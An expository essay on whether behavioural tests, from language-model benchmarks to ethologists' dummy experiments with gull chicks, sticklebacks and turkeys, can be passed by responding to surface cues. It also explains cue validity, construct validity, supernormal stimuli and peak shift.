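# Whether behavioural benchmarks can be fooled by surface features

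## What a behavioural test measures and how a cue can stand in for it

A behavioural test assesses a capacity that nobody can observe directly. The tester presents material to an animal, a person or a machine and infers from the responses whether it has the capacity. This inference can fail when a simple feature of the material usually accompanies the right answer, because a system that responds only to that feature may give the same responses as a system that has the capacity.

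Gull chicks beg by pecking at the red spot on a parent's bill, which makes the parent bring up food. Ross-Smith (2009) recounts in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus* that they peck even faster at a thin red stick with three white stripes painted at the end. In a standard test of language software, the software must judge how one sentence bears on another. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, removed the nouns from the sentence pairs and found that current AI models still labelled more pairs correctly than they would by guessing, although human readers find many of the pairs difficult or impossible without the nouns.

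Neither result shows by itself that chicks cannot recognise a parent or that the models cannot follow a sentence.

### From construct to score

Psychologists use the word "construct" for the abstract capacity a test is meant to assess, such as the ability to count or to reason about cause and effect. Nobody can measure a construct directly, so the tester picks a task that should draw on it, such as solving arithmetic problems. The individual problems are the stimuli, and a rule turns the responses to them into a score.

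The usual test for an AI system is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with agreed answers and a scoring rule. Anyone can run it on a new system and compare the result with those of older ones. Many benchmarks now test large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots. Developers train these models to predict the next word in vast amounts of text by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters. The trained model can attempt almost any task described in words. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 of these benchmarks and divided each into much the same links of construct, task and score. In GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to write a short answer to a word problem, and the score is the share of answers that exactly match the key.

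The tester builds this chain from construct to score, then infers from a high score that the construct is present. That inference is safe only if correct responses are hard to produce without the construct. A cue is a feature of the stimulus that predicts the correct answer but is not what the test is meant to measure, and it breaks the chain between stimulus and response. A system that lacks the capacity being tested can then score high even if the task is sensible, the answer key is free of errors and the scoring is exact.

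Natural language inference, the sentence exercise from the opening, is an example. The solver sees a premise and a hypothesis and must decide whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). Given the premise "A man is sitting in a dim restaurant", the hypothesis "He is eating food" is neutral, since he may still be waiting for his order. The construct is the ability to work out what one sentence implies about another, which requires reading both. But in MNLI, a widely used benchmark for this task, words such as "not", "no" and "never" appear more often in hypotheses whose correct label is contradiction. A program that ignored the premise and looked only for these words would therefore gain points without making any inference.

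Psychologists say a test has construct validity to the degree that its scores are evidence for claims about the construct, meaning the trait or ability being tested. A cue that a program can exploit lowers that validity. The idea comes from testing traits such as personality, where no one can check the result against the trait itself. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, explains that it matters for AI because users care mainly about whether a system can do mathematics, not how it does on a particular set of problems. Bean and colleagues found that only 53.4% of the articles they reviewed offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure.

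A benchmark can also mislead because it uses a poor sample of questions, even when the system does real arithmetic on every item. If the questions come from an exam that students sit without calculators, the examiners will have chosen numbers that are easy to handle, and a good score will not predict performance on awkward ones.

### Chance level and cue validity

A test score is hard to interpret without knowing chance level, the score that blind guessing would earn. With *k* equally common answers, chance level is 1/*k*, which is 50% on a two-choice test, about 33% on a natural language inference test with three labels, and 25% on an exam with four options.

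Guessing alone seldom explains all the help that a test's format provides. *From Small to Large* (2026) reports tests of twelve current language models on medical exam questions with and without the answer options. Mean accuracy across three benchmarks was 82.3% with the options and 50.9% without them. A model that answered 50.9% of questions unaided and guessed at random among four options on the rest would score about 63%, so something other than guessing accounts for the remaining 19 points or so. Part of that gain may reflect medical skill, since recognising a diagnosis in a list is a skill of a sort, and free answers may also be harder to mark fairly. Part may come from cues in the options' wording, but the two averages don't show how much each of these contributes.

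A cue's usefulness depends on its validity, which Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, define as the relative frequency with which the cue predicts the target correctly. Their task was to judge which of two German cities had more people, using the 83 cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants. When only one of the two cities had a football team in the top division, that city was larger in 87% of cases.

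Let *q* be the share of a test's items on which the cue points to the correct answer. A system that only follows the cue scores *q*, so if *q* = 0.8, it scores 80% without having any of the capacity the test is meant to measure. On a two-choice test, a cue with *q* = 0.5 is useless, but one with *q* = 0.2 is as useful as one with *q* = 0.8 to a system that has learned to choose the opposite answer.

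Most cues are silent on some items. Suppose a cue points to an answer on a share *d* of the items and is right on a share *v* of those. A system that follows it where it can and guesses elsewhere will score, on a two-choice test,

*dv* + (1 − *d*)/2.

A perfect cue that rarely applies does less damage to a test than a mediocre one that applies everywhere. Gigerenzer and Goldstein calculate that a cue with *d* = 0.5 and *v* = 0.8 yields 65% correct answers. The football cue is reliable but separates only 30% of city pairs, so it yields about 61%. The national capital cue is always right when it applies, but it applies to only 2% of pairs and yields 51%.

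Real systems may well mix strategies, and this is where scores become hard to read. Take a system that solves a share *c* of the items through the capacity itself and follows a cue on all the others, and assume the cue is just as reliable on those others as on the test as a whole. Its score is *s* = *c* + (1 − *c*)*q*, and so

*c* = (*s* − *q*)/(1 − *q*).

Suppose a model scores 90% on a two-choice test, and *q* is its chance of correctly answering an item it can't solve. If it guesses on those items, *q* is 0.5 and it has solved 80% of the test. If it uses a cue with *q* = 0.8, it has solved 50%. Only further tests can distinguish the two cases.

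### Shortcuts, memory and rules of thumb

Testing a model on held-back examples does not usually reveal whether it relies on a cue. Researchers usually divide their examples at random into a training set and a test set, which they hold back to check whether the model's learning carries over to new examples. This guards against a model that has merely memorised its training examples. But a cue that runs through the training set also runs through the test set, so a model that relies on it can still score well.

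As a toy demonstration in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small neural network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, every star was at the top right or bottom left and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to that of random guessing when position no longer matched shape, because it had learned where the objects were and nothing useful about their outlines. A shortcut is a decision rule like this one, which uses a cue to score well on the usual test and fails when the cue stops predicting the answer. Counting white pixels would have been another shortcut, since the stars were larger than the moons. Nothing in the training pictures showed that shape was the intended basis for the decision, and Geirhos and colleagues grant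 that the intended solution depends on what humans expect.

Contamination, the presence of test items in a model's training data, can raise a score just as much as a shortcut, because the model can reproduce answers it has already seen. It is hard to rule out for large language models, since their training text includes much of the web, benchmarks included. Newly written items can help distinguish the two. A model that relies on memory loses its advantage on new items, however closely they imitate the old ones. A shortcut keeps working on new items written in the old style, but fails when the cue is left out. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis made this comparison with 368 new items, and the results suggested that shortcuts are the main reason models do so well on MNLI without the nouns.

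Some answers take more than recall of a test item but less than the general ability that the benchmark is meant to measure. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, computer scientist Mitchell's write-up of a 2025 conference lecture, lists "approximate retrieval" separately among the reasons why benchmark scores mislead. Subbarao Kambhampati uses the term for a model piecing together an answer from similar questions in its training data when the exact question wasn't in that data.

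Relying on a single cue can be reasonable. Male toads judge a rival's size by the pitch of its croak before deciding whether to fight, and they sometimes mistake a small toad with a deep croak for a large one. Gigerenzer and Goldstein defend such heuristics, or rules of thumb, as a sensible way to cope with limited time and knowledge. They simulated one that chooses between two cities using only the most valid cue on which they differ. It matched or beat multiple regression and other methods that weigh all the available information.

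Whether a rule like this is a heuristic or a shortcut depends mostly on why someone asks the question. Any rule that is usually right serves a person who wants to know which city is larger, so the football rule is a fine heuristic for a quiz contestant. A tester already has the answers and wants to know whether the system has a capacity that will hold up on cases outside the test. The football rule is therefore a shortcut in a test of whether people know the populations of German cities.

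### What the test rewards and what the system uses

The claim that a rule using only the cue would score well on a test is easily confused with the claim that a particular animal or model responds to the cue. The two claims need different evidence, and either can be true without the other.

Trying to pass a test with the cue alone shows how much the cue reveals about the answers. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports 51% accuracy on MMMU-Pro, a set of questions about images with ten options each, when the solver saw only the options. Chance is 10%, so the options contain a lot of information about which answer is correct. The paper adds that a model which also sees the image and the question does not necessarily use this information.

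Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested both how much of a benchmark can be solved from cues and whether a model relies on them. They trained RoBERTa, a language model much smaller than today's, on the natural language inference benchmark SNLI. A version that saw only the hypotheses reached 70% accuracy, more than twice chance level, while a version that saw both premises and hypotheses reached 91%. To test whether the full model used the premise, they took items that could be solved from simple cues and rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed while the hypothesis stayed the same. A model that read only the hypothesis would have given the same answer as before. The full model mostly gave the new correct label, with accuracy between 76% and 90% for five of the six possible label changes. Accuracy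 was only 42% when the label changed from neutral to entailment, which suggests that the model still relied on the hypothesis to some extent.

That result came from one model on two datasets. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covers more tasks and more ways of using a model. It concludes that models which see the whole input may still rely on such cues, depending on the task and the data, so each case has to be checked separately. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested eight current models on complete new items that lacked the best-known cues, and all eight scored between 93% and 98%. These models can evidently label such pairs correctly without those cues. But MNLI still rewards the cues, so a high score on it doesn't show whether a model used anything else.

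A system can also rely on a cue without getting a misleading score. If the cue does not predict the correct answers, a system that always follows it scores at chance and gets no credit for a capacity it lacks. Similarly, the gull chick's response to the painted stick is some evidence about which features set off pecking. It becomes a testing problem only when someone takes pecks at a real parent as proof that the chick knows what a parent is.

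## How dummy experiments show which features an animal responds to

The painted stick that draws pecks from gull chicks is a dummy, an artificial stimulus that has only some of the features of a natural object. Researchers compare an animal's responses to several dummies to find out which features of a parent, rival or predator it responds to. The method comes from ethology, the biological study of animal behaviour. *A new foundation for the study of bird behaviour* (Birkhead and Schulze-Hagen, 2023) traces the field's foundations to a 1935 paper by the Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz, who later worked with the Dutch zoologist Niko Tinbergen on one of ethology's best-known experiments.

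The ornithologist David Lack showed a tuft of red breast feathers to English robins that were defending a territory. He also showed them a complete stuffed young robin whose breast was still spotted brown. The robins attacked the tuft and ignored the stuffed bird. Tinbergen (1948), in *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study*, calls features like the red feathers "sign stimuli", meaning a feature, or a small set of features, that is enough to elicit a response while the animal ignores much else that it can perceive. Tinbergen thought the robin unusual, because most responses depend on several features at once.

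### Building and comparing dummies

An experimenter first lists the features of the natural object that the animal could notice. For a gull's head, these include the colour of the bill, the colour and position of the patch on it, and the head's shape and movement. The experimenter then builds dummies that differ in only one of these features, so that a difference in response has only one likely cause. Testing every combination is rarely practical, since five features with three versions each would require 3⁵ = 243 dummies.

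The experimenter then shows each dummy equally often and for the same length of time, placing each one early in the order as often as late. Animals may become more responsive during a session or lose interest, and an unbalanced order would make these changes look like preferences. During each turn the experimenter counts a response chosen in advance, such as pecks. Ranking the dummies by their counts shows how much the feature that differs between them matters, and a new set of dummies can then vary the next feature.

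The ranking holds only for the response the experimenter counted. Male grayling butterflies can see colour but do not use it when chasing females. They pursued paper butterflies of every colour with equal vigour, so Tinbergen long believed that the species was colour-blind. But when the males were looking for flowers, they strongly preferred yellow and blue.

It is also easy to conclude too much when a response survives the loss of a feature. Male sticklebacks have a red belly in the breeding season. A researcher named Leiner found that females would still follow males under red light, which hides the colour, and he concluded that the red belly had no function. Tinbergen replied that sign stimuli add up, a principle he called "heterogeneous summation". His diagram of it amounts to saying that the female responds when

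*m* + *e*₁ + *e*₂ + *e*₃ ≥ *t*,

where *m* is her internal motivation, each *e* is the contribution of one external stimulus and *t* is a threshold.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the threshold *t* is 10, the female's motivation *m* is 4, and the male's courtship dance contributes 5, his red belly 3 and everything else 2. The total is 14, or 11 without the red, so she follows him either way and the colour seems irrelevant. If her motivation is only 2, removing the red lowers the total from 12 to 9, and she no longer follows. Experiments with the grayling butterfly gave some support to the idea that such contributions add up. A white model that glided past attracted few males, and Tinbergen found that painting it dark improved it as much as making it flutter.

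Tinbergen advised experimenters to compare how strongly an animal responds with and without a feature, since it may respond in both cases. If the responses don't differ, the experimenter should weaken the other stimuli or choose animals that are only moderately motivated. A highly motivated animal may respond to good and bad dummies alike even if it can tell them apart, as when a captive robin mated with a dead companion. The experimenter should also compare the best dummy with the live animal it imitates. If the live animal draws a stronger response, the dummy lacks some feature that matters.

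### The releasing mechanism

Lorenz and Tinbergen wanted to explain why animals respond to so little of what they can perceive. Thrushes about ten days old gaped for food at almost any moving object above eye level. When Tinbergen and a colleague lowered the same object below the thrushes' eye level, the birds did not gape, although they looked at it and so could see it. Lorenz and Tinbergen proposed that every unlearned response has its own "innate releasing mechanism" in the nervous system, which reacts to a few sign stimuli and sets off the behaviour.

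On this account, the mechanism belongs to a particular response rather than to an object. A female stickleback follows a red fish to the nest and enters it. She then lays her eggs when the male repeatedly prods her with his snout, or just as well when an experimenter removes him and prods her with a glass rod. The digger wasp, which preys on bees, also hunts in stages. It will hover beside any moving object of about the right size, including a stick on a thread, but it seizes the object only if it smells of honeybee. Neither animal needs to recognise a mate or a bee as such. The behaviour seems to depend on recognition because, in nature, one individual supplies all the stimuli in turn.

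The term lost favour partly because of the word "innate". *Ethology* (1964) recounts how critics attacked the impression Lorenz's writings gave that all behaviour is either innate or learned. *Dilemmas in the Constitution of and Exportation of Ethological Facts* (Burkhardt, 2008) describes how American psychologists resisted the idea. Daniel Lehrman published a famous critique of Lorenz's theory in 1953, and two years later Frank Beach suggested that a proper analysis of how behaviour develops in the individual would make the concept of instinct unnecessary.

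Some of the ethologists' own results were also hard to fit with a strict division between inborn and learned behaviour. Seitz, for example, found that a male cichlid fish reared alone would court a simple silvery ball, while males raised among their own species courted only live females. Experience had made the response more selective. Tinbergen accepted this and wrote that conditioning had changed the mechanism. If experience can do this, an adult animal's selective response is weak evidence that the selectivity is inborn.

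The word "mechanism" also implies more than dummy experiments show. They show that some features change a response and others do not. Saying that a releasing mechanism filters the stimuli names this result but doesn't explain which nerve cells do the filtering or how they come to do it. "Sign stimulus" is easier to defend because it describes the feature without making claims about the animal's internal workings, although Tinbergen reserved the term for innate behaviour.

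### Gull chicks and the red patch

The herring gull has a yellow bill with a red patch on the lower half. In 1937 the German zoologist Friedrich Goethe reported showing two stuffed gull heads to four newly hatched chicks. One head had its natural colours, and he had painted the patch on the other yellow. Two chicks from a nest pecked 66 times at the head with the red patch and 26 times at the other. Two chicks that had hatched in an incubator pecked 115 and 32 times. The incubator chicks' preference was at least as strong, though they had no parent to learn from.

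The plain bill still received 58 of the 239 pecks, about a quarter. The patch therefore encouraged pecking but was not necessary for it, although textbook accounts such as Macmillan's *Ethologists focused on the behavior of animals in their natural environment* call the red dot "necessary". Goethe's heads also did not show whether the chicks responded to red or to any patch that stood out from the bill. Tinbergen pointed out that testing other colours and positions would help to settle this, and he ran the experiment himself with cardboard models of gull heads.

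*Tinbergen revisited* (ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues, 2009) points out that Tinbergen's original data showed more pecks at a model with a black patch than at the one with a red patch. He later attributed this to an error in his method, since he had presented the red-patched model more often than any other, and he adjusted his figures to allow for it.

Showing a model more often can lower its score. Suppose a chick pecks 10 times when it first sees a red patch and two fewer times at each later showing, while it pecks 8 times at a black patch that it sees only once. After five showings, the red patch has drawn 10 + 8 + 6 + 4 + 2 = 30 pecks, or 6 per showing. The black patch appears to be the favourite, though the chick preferred red when both were new. Dividing the pecks by the number of showings does not remove the error, because the later showings lower the average.

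Ten Cate and colleagues tested Tinbergen's explanation with replicas of the original models. In their first experiment, they repeated his unequal schedule. Red was again not the most preferred colour, and the chicks lost interest in the red model disproportionately, as his explanation predicted. In the second experiment, they presented all the models equally often. The red-patched model moved to the top, while the others kept their order. Tinbergen's corrected figures matched these new results reasonably well, so the evidence still supported a preference for red.

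Tinbergen's account of the evidence was less accurate, as he came to describe an experiment with equal presentations that he had never carried out. Machteld (2013), a former student of Carel ten Cate, recalls that Tinbergen had left data sheets and models at Leiden University, where ten Cate noticed that the sheets differed from the published data. In an essay on the case, ten Cate found that Tinbergen's later publications departed further and further from the original data, including on when and how he had done the experiment. In a 2009 article on *Nature*'s website, quoted in Talpa's *The red spot*, the journalist John Whitfield compared the study to an anecdote that grew a little with each retelling.

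Ten Cate considers whether expectancy bias, the tendency to find what one expects, caused the changes. Keeping observers unaware of the predicted result can reduce this bias while they count, but it cannot stop an author from changing the account years later. The original records revealed the discrepancy, and repeating the experiment showed that the conclusion was still roughly right.

Tinbergen and Perdeck published a larger study of herring gull chicks in 1950, again counting pecks at coloured cardboard models. The striped red stick also comes from their work. Such experiments on colour also need to control for brightness, because cards that differ in colour usually differ in brightness too. Delius and Thompson, in *Brightness Dependence of Colour Preferences in Herring Gull Chicks*, showed that the chicks' colour preferences change with brightness. A ranking of red, yellow and black cards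 may therefore partly reflect how light or dark they are.

Even a well-controlled experiment that finds a preference does not show what the preference is for. Goethe noticed that gull chicks also pecked at cherries and red rubber soles. *The Pecking Response of Young Arctic Terns Sterna Macrura*, which also compared terns with herring gulls, questions whether the chicks' selectiveness is adapted specifically to feeding. Tern chicks pecked more at red, blue and silver than at other colours, and adding a contrasting spot to a bill increased the response. They pecked less at a plain red bill, the adult's natural colour in the breeding season, than at a red bill with the black tip that adults have in winter. If the response had evolved to closely match the bill that feeds them, they should have pecked more at the plain red one.

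### Sticklebacks and the red belly

In spring the male three-spined stickleback, a small fish, turns red on the throat and belly, builds a nest and defends a territory around it. Tinbergen and his colleagues made two series of models, one red underneath and the other the silvery colour of females and non-breeding males. Both series included dead sticklebacks and cruder imitations. They placed the models in more than 20 occupied territories, in irregular order and with pauses. The resident males attacked the red-bellied models much more intensely.

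In a second experiment they removed the owner of a territory and put a model in its place. Neighbouring males usually try to move in as soon as an owner has gone. A red-bellied model delayed them noticeably, but a silvery one hardly delayed them at all. Females followed only the red-bellied models.

Shape seemed to matter little, since a crude model with a red belly was more effective than a realistic one without it. But a model with a red back had much less effect, so the position of the red mattered. The sign stimulus was therefore red on the underside of a fish, and a list of separate features would omit this relation between colour and body.

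Male sticklebacks also responded to posture. A male threatens a rival by standing almost vertically with its head down, and models in this posture had more influence than horizontal ones, whether or not they were red. The experimenters could provoke fighting by pointing a model's head down, or courtship by pointing the same model's head up. Tinbergen's statement that a male treats any fish with a red belly as a rival leaves out the effect of posture. The response also depended on location, since a male attacked a red-bellied fish inside its own territory and fled from one outside it.

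Tinbergen's 1948 account gives no counts for these experiments, so a reader cannot tell how large the differences were or how many males went against the trend. A male raised in isolation responded to the same features, which suggests that sticklebacks need not learn them from each other, but this was a single animal. Ethologists of the time could be relaxed about sample sizes. Burkhardt recounts a 1949 conversation in which Lorenz said that he never attributed a behaviour to a species unless he had seen it at least five times. Tinbergen laughed and replied that Lorenz had often done so after seeing it once, and Lorenz conceded the point.

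To persuade a female to follow a model, someone had to move it in front of her. A person who expects the red model to succeed may unintentionally move it more convincingly, so colour and movement vary together. The experimenter can separate them by moving every model along the same path at the same speed. The tests may also exaggerate how much a female needs the colour when she meets a real male. A crude model lacks most of his other features, so, by the sum given earlier, red has to supply more of the total.

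Relying on a red belly usually works for a stickleback because a red object that enters its territory in spring is almost always another male. The cue therefore has high validity in Gigerenzer and Goldstein's sense. The dummies show that the fish relies on this cue because they have the red belly without being rivals.

### The hawk and the goose

In the spring of 1937 Tinbergen visited Lorenz at his home in Altenberg, Austria, where they tested how young birds react to predators overhead. They pulled cardboard shapes along a rope between two tall trees, above turkeys, greylag geese and several kinds of duck that Lorenz had reared by hand. They varied the dummies' shape, speed and direction. The young turkeys gave alarm calls much more readily when the shape had a short neck, as hawks do, than when it had a long neck, as geese do. According to Burkhardt, shape did not seem to matter to the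 geese or the ducks.

A single dummy produced the effect. Its wings were close to one end of the body, leaving a short end and a long end. It looked like a hawk with a short neck and a long tail when the short end went first, and like a goose with a long neck and a short tail when the long end went first. The "hawk" alarmed the turkeys, but they were calmer under the "goose". Lorenz and Tinbergen concluded that natural selection had given young turkeys an inborn response to the shape of a predator.

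The reversible dummy cleverly used the same piece of card as both hawk and goose, so size, colour and area could not explain the difference in the birds' responses. But reversing the card could not control for what the birds had already seen. Speed also needed separate control, because the turkeys were most alarmed when the short-necked shape moved slowly.

Tinbergen also generalised beyond the turkeys, writing in 1948 that many birds flee from anything overhead with a short neck, whatever its wings, tail or colour. In 1955 three American psychologists, Hirsch, Lindley and Tolman, tried the experiment on white leghorn chickens, found no such effect and declared the hypothesis untenable. Tinbergen and Lorenz objected that a test on one species, especially a domesticated one, cannot disprove a finding about another. Burkhardt considers the objection entirely valid. But by the same reasoning,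 a result from turkeys could not establish how other birds respond.

In 1961, Lorenz's student Wolfgang Schleidt went back to turkeys and found that young ones responded to the speed of the dummies rather than to specific shapes. They seem to respond to relative speed, meaning how fast an object crosses the sky for its size. A large shape and a small one on the same rope move equally fast in metres per second, but the large one takes longer to cover its own length. Changing a dummy's size without adjusting its speed therefore changes its relative speed too.

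Schleidt's birds at first feared shapes of every kind, but their fear faded as the trials went on. This habituation, the weakening of a response to something that keeps appearing without consequence, can leave birds more afraid of hawk shapes than of others without any inborn knowledge of hawks. Young birds that live among geese and ducks often see long-necked shapes overhead and soon stop reacting to them. They see hawks less often, so the short-necked shape still alarms them. A test at that stage would show the difference that Lorenz and Tinbergen reported.

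To check this, Schleidt tested five turkeys with no such history, which had grown up indoors in a room without windows. The results again favoured habituation over an inborn response to the hawk shape. *The hawk/goose story* (Moura-Neto, Schleidt and Shalter, 2011) returned to the original experiments and the habituation explanation half a century later. The gull chicks similarly lost interest in the red-patched model, but this hid a real preference for a feature, whereas habituation in the turkeys could create the appearance of such a preference.

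Some later evidence, however, suggests that young birds of some species register the difference in shape from the start. In 1980 Helmut Mueller and Patricia Parker reported that the heart rates of mallard ducklings varied more under hawk models than under goose models. They had kept the ducklings in a brooder and carried them to the laboratory in opaque containers, so the birds had no experience of anything flying overhead. A 1982 experiment found a similar difference in domestic chicks, though the chicks showed no obvious fear in their behaviour. These findings support a weaker claim than the original one, which was that the short neck makes young birds flee.

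Despite these doubts, the original drawings appeared on the covers of two important textbooks of animal behaviour in 1966 and 1967, after Schleidt had published his results. Aubrey Manning, who wrote one of the two, knew of Schleidt's work and concluded that wild birds probably have a releasing mechanism for birds of prey, triggered partly by relative speed. S. Dillon Ripley, the secretary of the Smithsonian Institution, promoted the idea that a raptor's silhouette could keep songbirds from flying into windows, and the Smithsonian's museum shop began selling raptor stickers for windowpanes. People still use them, although Burkhardt, relying on Schleidt, writes that there is no evidence that they work.

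## Why an exaggerated feature can draw more response than the real object

Most dummies draw a weaker response than the objects they imitate, but a few draw a stronger one. Ethologists call these supernormal stimuli. The striped red stick is one for gull chicks. Ringed plovers, which are small wading birds, lay light brown eggs with dark brown speckles, but Koehler and Zagarus reported in 1937 that the birds preferred dummy eggs with black speckles on white.

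These preferences are puzzling because evolution and experience have shaped the animal's behaviour around real eggs and real parents, so one would expect the real object to draw the strongest response. One explanation is that animals add up separate features, so that more of one can make up for less of another. Another is that the response to an object also depends on what the animal has learned, or evolved, not to respond to.

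### Features that add up

Alfred Seitz's rule of heterogeneous summation, formulated around 1940, says that the separate features of an object each add to an animal's response. If they do, as in the stickleback example, a dummy with one exaggerated feature can draw a stronger response than the natural object. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a real egg gets 4 points for its size, 3 for its colour and 3 for its speckles, for a total of 10. A plain dummy of the same colour gets nothing for speckles, but if it is large enough to get 8 points for size, its total is 11.

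The best-known test of the rule used herring gulls, which roll an egg back into the nest when they find it on the rim. Gerard Baerends, a former student of Tinbergen, led the work. According to the University of Groningen, he decorated about two hundred fake eggs and took them to a gull colony on the Dutch island of Terschelling. Over twelve breeding seasons between 1951 and 1974, his group offered the birds pairs of dummies and recorded their choices (Ruwet, 1999, *L'univers du goéland argenté (Larus argentatus)*).

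A gull's choice between two eggs shows which it prefers but not by how much. Baerends and his colleague Jaap Kruijt therefore measured preferences in terms of egg size. Suppose a gull prefers a green egg to a brown one of the same size. The experimenter offers larger and larger brown eggs until the gull switches, and the ratio of the two sizes at that point measures how strongly the gull prefers green. The same method can measure a gull's habit of favouring one side of the nest, which would otherwise distort the results. If features contribute separately to the response, the ratio for green should be the same whether the eggs are large or small, speckled or plain.

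The results broadly fitted the rule. Among dummies between half and twice the length of a real egg, the gulls were more likely to retrieve larger ones. They preferred green, followed by brown, yellow, blue and red, although their own eggs are usually close to brown. They also preferred a light background with many small, dark speckles. When the experimenters varied several features at once, their effects seemed to add up. A green dummy with dense, dark speckles, one and a half times the size of a normal egg, was clearly supernormal.

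In its own account, the University of Groningen says the gulls responded mainly to shape and size, and little to dots or colour. That seems inconsistent with the detailed results, which rank both colours and speckling. Shape mattered less than one might expect, since the birds still retrieved and incubated cylinders and prisms, though less readily than egg-shaped dummies.

A rule such as a gull's preference for larger eggs can lack a built-in upper limit. The preference does the gull no harm as long as no egg in the colony is twice the normal length, so neither learning nor natural selection would set a point at which it stops. The experiments did find a weaker tendency to favour the normal size, which the researchers attributed to fear of the largest dummy eggs. If they were right, the attraction kept growing with size, but a separate fear response opposed it.

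The evidence for simple addition has weak points. The experimenters chose each new pair of eggs based on the bird's previous choice, and their published rules leave so much to judgement that another team would struggle to repeat the procedure exactly. Dummies painted to look like real eggs were also less effective than real eggs, and nobody explained why, so the list of features was probably incomplete. Other species may combine features differently. *The functional organization of anti-predator behaviour in the pied flycatcher* concludes that these small songbirds recognise an owl, a shrike or a woodpecker by features that interact, so the effect of one depends on the others. It proposes a weighted sum to allow for this.

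Even where addition works, it does not explain why each feature contributes as much as it does. For example, it can describe how a gull gives more weight to green than to brown, but it cannot explain why a bird with brown eggs should do so.

### Generalisation and peak shift

Psychologists studying learning met a similar problem in the laboratory. An animal that has learned to respond to one stimulus also responds to similar ones, a tendency called generalisation. A pigeon that has earned food by pecking at a green light will also peck at a slightly yellower one, though less often. A graph of its responses against the colour of the light is called a generalisation gradient, and it usually has a single peak at the trained colour.

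The peak can move if the animal also learns that a similar stimulus brings no reward, an effect called peak shift. Hanson trained pigeons to peck at a light of 550 nanometres (nm) but not at a second light, which was between 555 and 590 nm depending on the group. When he then tested them with other colours, they pecked most at wavelengths below 550 nm, on the side away from the unrewarded light. The shift was larger when the unrewarded wavelength was closer to the rewarded one.

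The psychologist Kenneth Spence had proposed an explanation in 1937, more than twenty years before Hanson's experiment. Reward creates a bell-shaped gradient of attraction around the rewarded stimulus, and lack of reward creates a gradient of inhibition around the unrewarded one. The animal's response is the first minus the second. Put the rewarded stimulus at *x* = 0 and the unrewarded one at *x* = −1, and let the inhibition be half as strong as the attraction:

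response = exp(−*x*²/2) − 0.5·exp(−(*x* + 1)²/2).

| Position of the stimulus | Attraction | Inhibition | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* = −1 (unrewarded) | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| *x* = 0 (rewarded) | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| *x* = 0.29 | 0.96 | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| *x* = 1 | 0.61 | 0.07 | 0.54 |

The strongest response comes at about *x* = 0.29, a stimulus the animal has never encountered. A bell curve is nearly flat at its top, so a small step away from the rewarded stimulus reduces attraction by only 0.04. The same step reduces inhibition by about 0.09, because the inhibition curve is steep there. Further out, attraction falls faster than inhibition, so the response declines. If the unrewarded stimulus moves away to *x* = −2, the peak moves back to about *x* = 0.11, and if it moves to −3, the peak is only 0.02 from the rewarded stimulus. Hanson's pigeons showed the same pattern.

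The theory also implies no shift if the unrewarded condition is equally unlike every test stimulus. Jenkins and Harrison rewarded pigeons for responding to a 1,000-hertz tone but not to silence, and the birds still responded most at or near 1,000 hertz.

Other results are hard to explain by subtraction. In the example, the response peaks at 0.74, whereas attraction alone would reach 1.00, so learning about the unrewarded stimulus should make the animal respond less overall. In practice, such training can make it respond more than before, an effect called behavioural contrast, which subtraction alone cannot explain. Kalish and Guttman rewarded pigeons for pecking at two wavelengths only 10 nm apart. Adding two bell curves that nearly coincide would almost double the response in the middle, but the pigeons' response rose only slightly. Spence also had to assume the shape of the curves, and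 bell curves cannot produce a response that keeps rising as a sound gets louder.

### Whether the two effects share a mechanism

Ghirlanda and Enquist, in *The Geometry of Stimulus Control*, tried to derive the shape of the gradients from the sense organs. They describe a stimulus by how strongly it activates each receptor cell in the eye or ear, on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap between two stimuli *a* and *b* is the sum of the products, cell by cell:

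*a*·*b* = *a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*b*ₙ.

If *s*⁺ is the stimulus that the animal responds to and *s*⁻ the one it does not, the model ranks any new stimulus *s* by

*d*(*s*) = *s*·*s*⁺ − *s*·*s*⁻.

The animal should respond most to the stimulus with the highest *d*.

Suppose two sounds differ only in how strongly they activate one cell, 0.6 for the rewarded sound *s*⁺ and 0.2 for the unrewarded sound *s*⁻. A new sound that activates this cell at level *y* and is otherwise the same has *d* = 0.6*y* − 0.2*y* = 0.4*y*. The rewarded sound scores 0.24, but a louder one with *y* = 0.9 scores 0.36. Under this rule, a stronger version of a familiar stimulus can overlap with the original more than the original overlaps with itself, so the response keeps rising until the cells reach their limit. If the quieter sound is the rewarded one, the slope reverses and even quieter sounds draw more response.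 Huff and colleagues found both patterns in rats trained with noises of 78 and 87 decibels. The rats' responses rose from the unrewarded level towards the rewarded one, whichever was louder.

Colour works differently because a change in wavelength raises the activity of some cells and lowers that of others, while the total stays about the same, so there is no simple way to have more of a colour. The model then predicts a peak in responding, which shifts away from the unrewarded stimulus, *s*⁻, only when the two training stimuli activate many of the same cells. It also implies a matching dip on the far side of *s*⁻, where animals respond least. This dip is hard to see when animals hardly respond to anything in that range. Guttman made it visible by first rewarding pigeons at 19 wavelengths, which raised their pecking across the whole range, and then training them to distinguish 550 from 560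 nm.

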